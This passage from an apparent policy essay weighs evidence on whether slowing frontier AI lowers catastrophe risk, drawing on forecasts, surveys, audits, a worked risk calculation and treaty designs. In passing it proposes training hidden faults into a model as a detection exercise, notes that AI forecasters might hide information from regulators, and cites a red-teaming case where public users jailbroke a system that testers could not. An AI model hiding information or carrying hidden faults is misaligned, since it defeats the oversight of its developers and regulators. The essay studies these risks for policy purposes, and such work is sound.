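| Change in who leads | Rivals also slow down when the leading models stop improving. | Rivals keep their pace, and those that take the lead have weaker safeguards. |
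| Speed of resumption | Progress returns to about its normal rate after the limit ends. | Developers make a year or more of progress in a few months and skip the usual testing. |
| Chance that the limit is badly made or never lifted | The law keeps the parts meant to prevent catastrophe, and officials follow the agreed conditions for ending it. | Legislators drop those parts, or officials extend the limit without new evidence. |

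Researchers could make some of these observations only during or after a real slowdown, but they could start on the second row now. One team could train hidden faults into a model, and other teams could spend either one month or six searching for them. This would show whether extra time helps with one part of the work, though it would not measure the risk of extinction.

The third row needs a model of how rivals keep up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a country six months behind the leader that would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. It takes that long because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there are fewer of these to copy as the gap closes. The 81% is derived from the assumption that catching up takes 12 months, not measured, so a real pause could prove it wrong.

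The same model shows why an evaluation should measure global risk. Two of the rules Gan examines, a cap on monthly risk and a required wait before using new models for research, make the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe. But if the other country keeps racing, both rules raise global risk.

### What conditional forecasts can show

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, collected such forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent forecasting record. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress was slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of the world's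 population within five years.

The forecasters were told how fast AI progressed but not why, so their forecasts don't show that slowing AI would remove eight percentage points of risk. Progress might be slow because advanced AI is hard to build, in which case nobody is close to building a dangerous system. If governments instead held back a technology that was nearly ready, some developers might continue in secret, and unused chips might pile up.

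A more useful question would name a policy. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) says a forecast must specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places covered, and the part AI must have played, so that people can later agree whether it came true. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that a Chinese company will have the top score on a named test in June 2028, both if the United States caps capability research by June 2027 and if it does not.

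Even the difference between those two estimates might not be the effect of the cap, because Congress would be more likely to pass a cap after a frightening accident, and the accident itself could change what China does. Abaluck says that regulators would ideally want to know how much a policy changes the risk, but that such forecasts depend heavily on the policy's details. Comparing forecasts from just before and just after a very close vote would partly isolate the policy's effect, since little else would have changed.

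Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tried policy forecasts in a 2023 workshop with the Future of Life Institute. In one comparison about hardware policies, participants put the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030 at 51% in one case and 68% in the other. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so replacing a few participants could have changed the result.

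Nobody can check a forecaster's record on extinction, so Abaluck would test forecasters on events that happen often, such as model releases, test scores and minor security incidents. A good record on these would justify some trust, but the skill might not extend to a catastrophe unlike any before it.

Experts can also misjudge whether the condition in a forecast has already been met. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risks, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI achieved certain test results. But the experts underestimated what AI could already do.

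Better forecasts may not bring the two sides together soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, skeptics and people worried about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points, and they could account for only about one of those points. They were closer on severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, to which the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

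In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a way to choose better questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views on AI risk. They then estimated how much people could expect to learn from each answer. Researchers could use this method for questions about slowing AI, starting with the five quantities in the table.

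### What surveys of experts can show

Surveys show what experts believe and want, which helps to predict whether a slowdown would find support. They cannot show what it would do.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, about 35% wanted slower progress, 27% were content with the current pace, and the remaining 38% or so wanted faster progress. Three times as many wanted "much faster" progress as wanted "much slower" progress.

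*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) objects that asking researchers for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain they are. In its survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as the one thing that worried them most. But someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Only 7.6% of those invited responded, and the survey dates from mid-2024, before much of the progress that led to the calls for pacing.

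*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 people who work in national security, and their answers were more cautious. A majority thought the risk of catastrophe was already at or above the level they would accept, and respondents generally leaned toward safety over speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. A preference for caution also does not show whether a particular law would make anyone safer.

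Interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire misses. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. Such explanations can help researchers decide what to measure, though 25 interviews cannot show how common a view is.

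### What policy exercises can show

In a policy exercise, participants work through a possible future together. At the 2023 Metaculus workshop, one group imagined a lasting pause in AI development. In its scenario, terrorists use AI in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries. The United States then leads a treaty against the largest training runs, and China joins to keep its access to computing power.

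The story also assumes that China is at least five years behind, while Raschka recently estimated a gap of about three months. So the exercise is a poor guide to what China would do now, but it does show that this route to a pause depends on how far behind China is.

Organizers could run the same exercise several times with different leads, or secretly tell one team to cheat and see how long the others took to notice. This would expose gaps in a plan, such as an agreement that does not say who may order an inspection. It would not show how often real governments would cheat, because the players don't risk losing elections or companies.

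### What comparisons before and after a limit can show

When one company slows down and others do not, researchers can compare how each one's progress changes. Suppose every company's test score normally rises by four points a quarter. In a quarter when one company pauses, it gains one point and its rivals gain five. The paused company gained three points less than usual and its rivals gained one more, so the standard method estimates that the pause reduced the company's gain by four points.

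That method assumes the pause did not affect the rivals. If they gained the extra point by hiring the paused company's researchers, the pause set the company back three points and gave its rivals one. If the whole field was speeding up, four is the right figure. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short and too partial for anyone to tell these cases apart.

Comparing countries has the same problem, because a limit in one can send chips and researchers to another. There are also few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

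Past technologies offer more cases, but people can choose the ones that support their view. A supporter of a pause can cite the seven-month moratorium on recombinant DNA, and an opponent can cite Germany's nuclear phase-out. The records are also incomplete, because signed treaties are easier to find than negotiations that failed early. A study of signed treaties will therefore make agreement between rivals look easier than it is.

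Researchers can reduce this bias by deciding which cases qualify before they look at the outcomes. AI Impacts did something similar when it searched several hundred graphs for overhang instead of starting with famous examples. But a fair search may find very few cases that resemble AI, as the AI Impacts search did.

### What audited disclosure can show

Audits of how companies use their chips would provide some of the most direct evidence on time gained. Larsen and Dean want companies' records to show who ran each research job, on which chips and when. Companies would convert different chips to a common unit and count idle ones separately, so that they couldn't present unused chips as a sign of restraint.

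A cap on the share of computing power used for capability research could be tested at a company where audits showed that this share had fallen from 64% to 15%. If the company's models still improved at the old rate, the cap would be doing little to delay AI progress. If they improved more slowly than before, while progress at similar companies did not slow, the cap would probably be working.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors can verify the amount and allocation of computing power now or will be able to soon. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that broad totals, such as the share of chips used for training, reveal little about secret development. Disclosures about computing power are therefore better evidence about companies that cooperate than about those that cheat. They show how much computing power went to safety research, but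 not whether that research made AI safer.

### Finding the estimate that reverses the verdict

Someone who has rough estimates of all five quantities can combine them and then change one at a time. Take an invented case in which the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a slowdown. The slowdown gains two years, and each year removes 15% of the remaining risk. Faster progress afterward then raises what remains by 5%, so the risk falls to about 22.8%. There is also a 20% chance that a less careful rival takes the lead, which makes the risk 40%, and a 3% chance that nobody ever lifts the limit, which counts here as a catastrophe. The overall risk is

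3% + 97% × (80% × 22.8% + 20% × 40%) ≈ 28.4%.

The slowdown helps by only about 1.6 percentage points. The last column shows how far each estimate can move, with the others unchanged, before the slowdown does net harm.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Net harm if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gained | 2 years | 1 to 3 years | below about 1.5 years |
| Remaining risk removed per year | 15% | 5% to 25% | below about 11% |
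| Chance that a less careful rival takes the lead | 20% | 10% to 40% | above about 29% |
| Extra risk from faster progress afterward | 5% | 0% to 10% | above about 14% |
| Chance that nobody lifts the limit | 3% | 1% to 4% | above about 5% |

Changing any one of the first three inputs within its plausible range could reverse the conclusion, so they are most worth studying. For example, someone who accepted the other best guesses but put the chance of a permanent ban at 10% would oppose this slowdown, because the overall risk would be about 34%.

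Changing one input at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. If each year removed 13% of the remaining risk and the rival's chance of taking the lead were 25%, the overall risk would be just over 30%. Together, these changes would reverse the result, although neither would do so alone. The inputs may also depend on each other, since a stricter limit might gain more time but be harder to lift.

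Gan tested two ways of slowing AI development in his model of the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts. The results depend heavily on how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If it doesn't reduce risk at all, requiring companies to use most of their computing power for customers and safety research raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with each dangerous model. Across ten versions of the model in which safety research does help, the same rule lowers the risk by between 15 and 71 points. Requiring a wait before new models can be used for research has a less consistent effect, ranging from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point decrease.

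Gan's main scenario assumes that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later risk. He worked backward to this figure from the AI Futures Project's guess that good regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the figure is that guess in another form.

He also estimates what better evidence would be worth to a regulator that wants to cap monthly risk without delaying any advance by more than a year. If the regulator can establish only that safety research is at least 69% as effective as he assumes, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services when it meets both limits. If it can establish that the research is at least as effective as he assumes, the loss falls to about 4%.

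### A slowdown designed to produce evidence

Governments could learn much more from a slowdown if they planned the measurements before it began. Supporters and critics would each publish predictions for the five quantities. An independent body would record how fast AI was improving, how far behind rivals were and how companies used their chips. Without this plan, each side could afterward choose whichever measure best supported its view.

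A one-year American cap on capability research might have these rules:

- It ends early if a less careful rival is about to take the lead.
- It continues for another six months only if audits show that companies have complied, progress has slowed and safety researchers are still finding and correcting serious faults.
- In every other case it ends on schedule, with the cap rising in steps so that each new model can be tested.

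The second rule puts the burden of proof on those who want an extension. Someone who thought AI was extremely dangerous might reverse it and keep the cap until there was good evidence for lifting it. Setting either rule in advance would be clearer than arguing about the burden of proof after the year was over.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He proposes a five-year limit on the computing power used for training, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built large data center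 so far took to construct.

Finke would set the conditions later, because a period under limits would show how the limits affect safety research. Waiting makes sense for the exact thresholds, but governments could still decide at the start what to measure.

Finke's comparison of possible conditions for lifting the limit shows why one measure is not enough. A set date is easy to verify, but its passing is little evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to judge. A condition that no accidents occur could be manipulated, because someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Tests can also mislead. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded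 on all ten within five days.

Five years may also be too long between reviews. In an example from Gan's paper on agreements, a country that secretly resumed development at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch the leader. Two years into the pause, it would need only about six months, because chips would have piled up. The other country would have less time to respond, so it would need more inspections. With Gan's illustrative costs, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. A long agreement would need frequent reviews, cheaper inspections or limits on new chips.

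A slowdown could also start and end based on forecasts instead of dates. Abaluck proposes giving several AI systems confidential access to companies' code and research so they can estimate the chance of particular disasters. Development would pause if the estimates rose too high, and resume after the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. But companies or their AI systems might hide information, and someone would still have to decide how much risk was too much.

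*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), gives a theoretical reason to prefer a speed limit that adjusts to new information. When a regulator does not know how a company learns, such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. People learn about a new technology both by using more of it and by waiting, so a permanent ban gives up most of what they could learn from use, and a race gives up what they could learn from waiting.

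A temporary trial can't fully test a long-term limit, because companies that expect a limit to end in a year will keep their researchers, go on buying chips and prepare for the restart, which they might not do under an open-ended ban. A successful one-year slowdown would therefore be good evidence about another short one, but much weaker evidence about a limit lasting ten years.

### If the sign stays unknown

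Even after this work, people might still not know whether slowing AI would help or do harm. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a forum essay, summarizes Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that we have no justified reason to prefer either pausing AI or continuing it. According to the essay, one choice is better overall only if it is better in every scenario, and each is better in only some.

The essay suggests comparing the worst outcome of each choice instead. This also produces a tie, since a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe whether or not careful developers paused. Neither rule accounts for how likely each scenario is. Probabilities would usually break the tie, but people who doubt them won't accept the result.

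Continuing AI development at its current pace also has unknown effects, so uncertainty about whether slowing it would help or harm is no reason to favor continuing. Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. The national security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether people would notice a loss of control over AI before it was too late.

The essay's advice is to take small steps that leave room to change direction. Suppose a long slowdown is equally likely to lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points or to raise it by five, so its average effect is zero. A short trial adds half a point of risk but correctly shows whether the slowdown would help 80% of the time. If governments continue only after a good result, they lower the risk by 1.5 points on average, or one point after subtracting the risk added by the trial. If the trial were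 right only 60% of the time, its added risk would cancel the average benefit.

Governments can test a policy by trying it only if they can reverse its effects. Repealing a slowdown would not bring back a chip industry that it had driven abroad, and governments could not undo the launch of a misaligned superintelligence. Independent testing, audited disclosure and research on inspection are easier to reverse, and they would be useful whether or not governments later slowed AI. But they would also make it easier to impose a bad slowdown.
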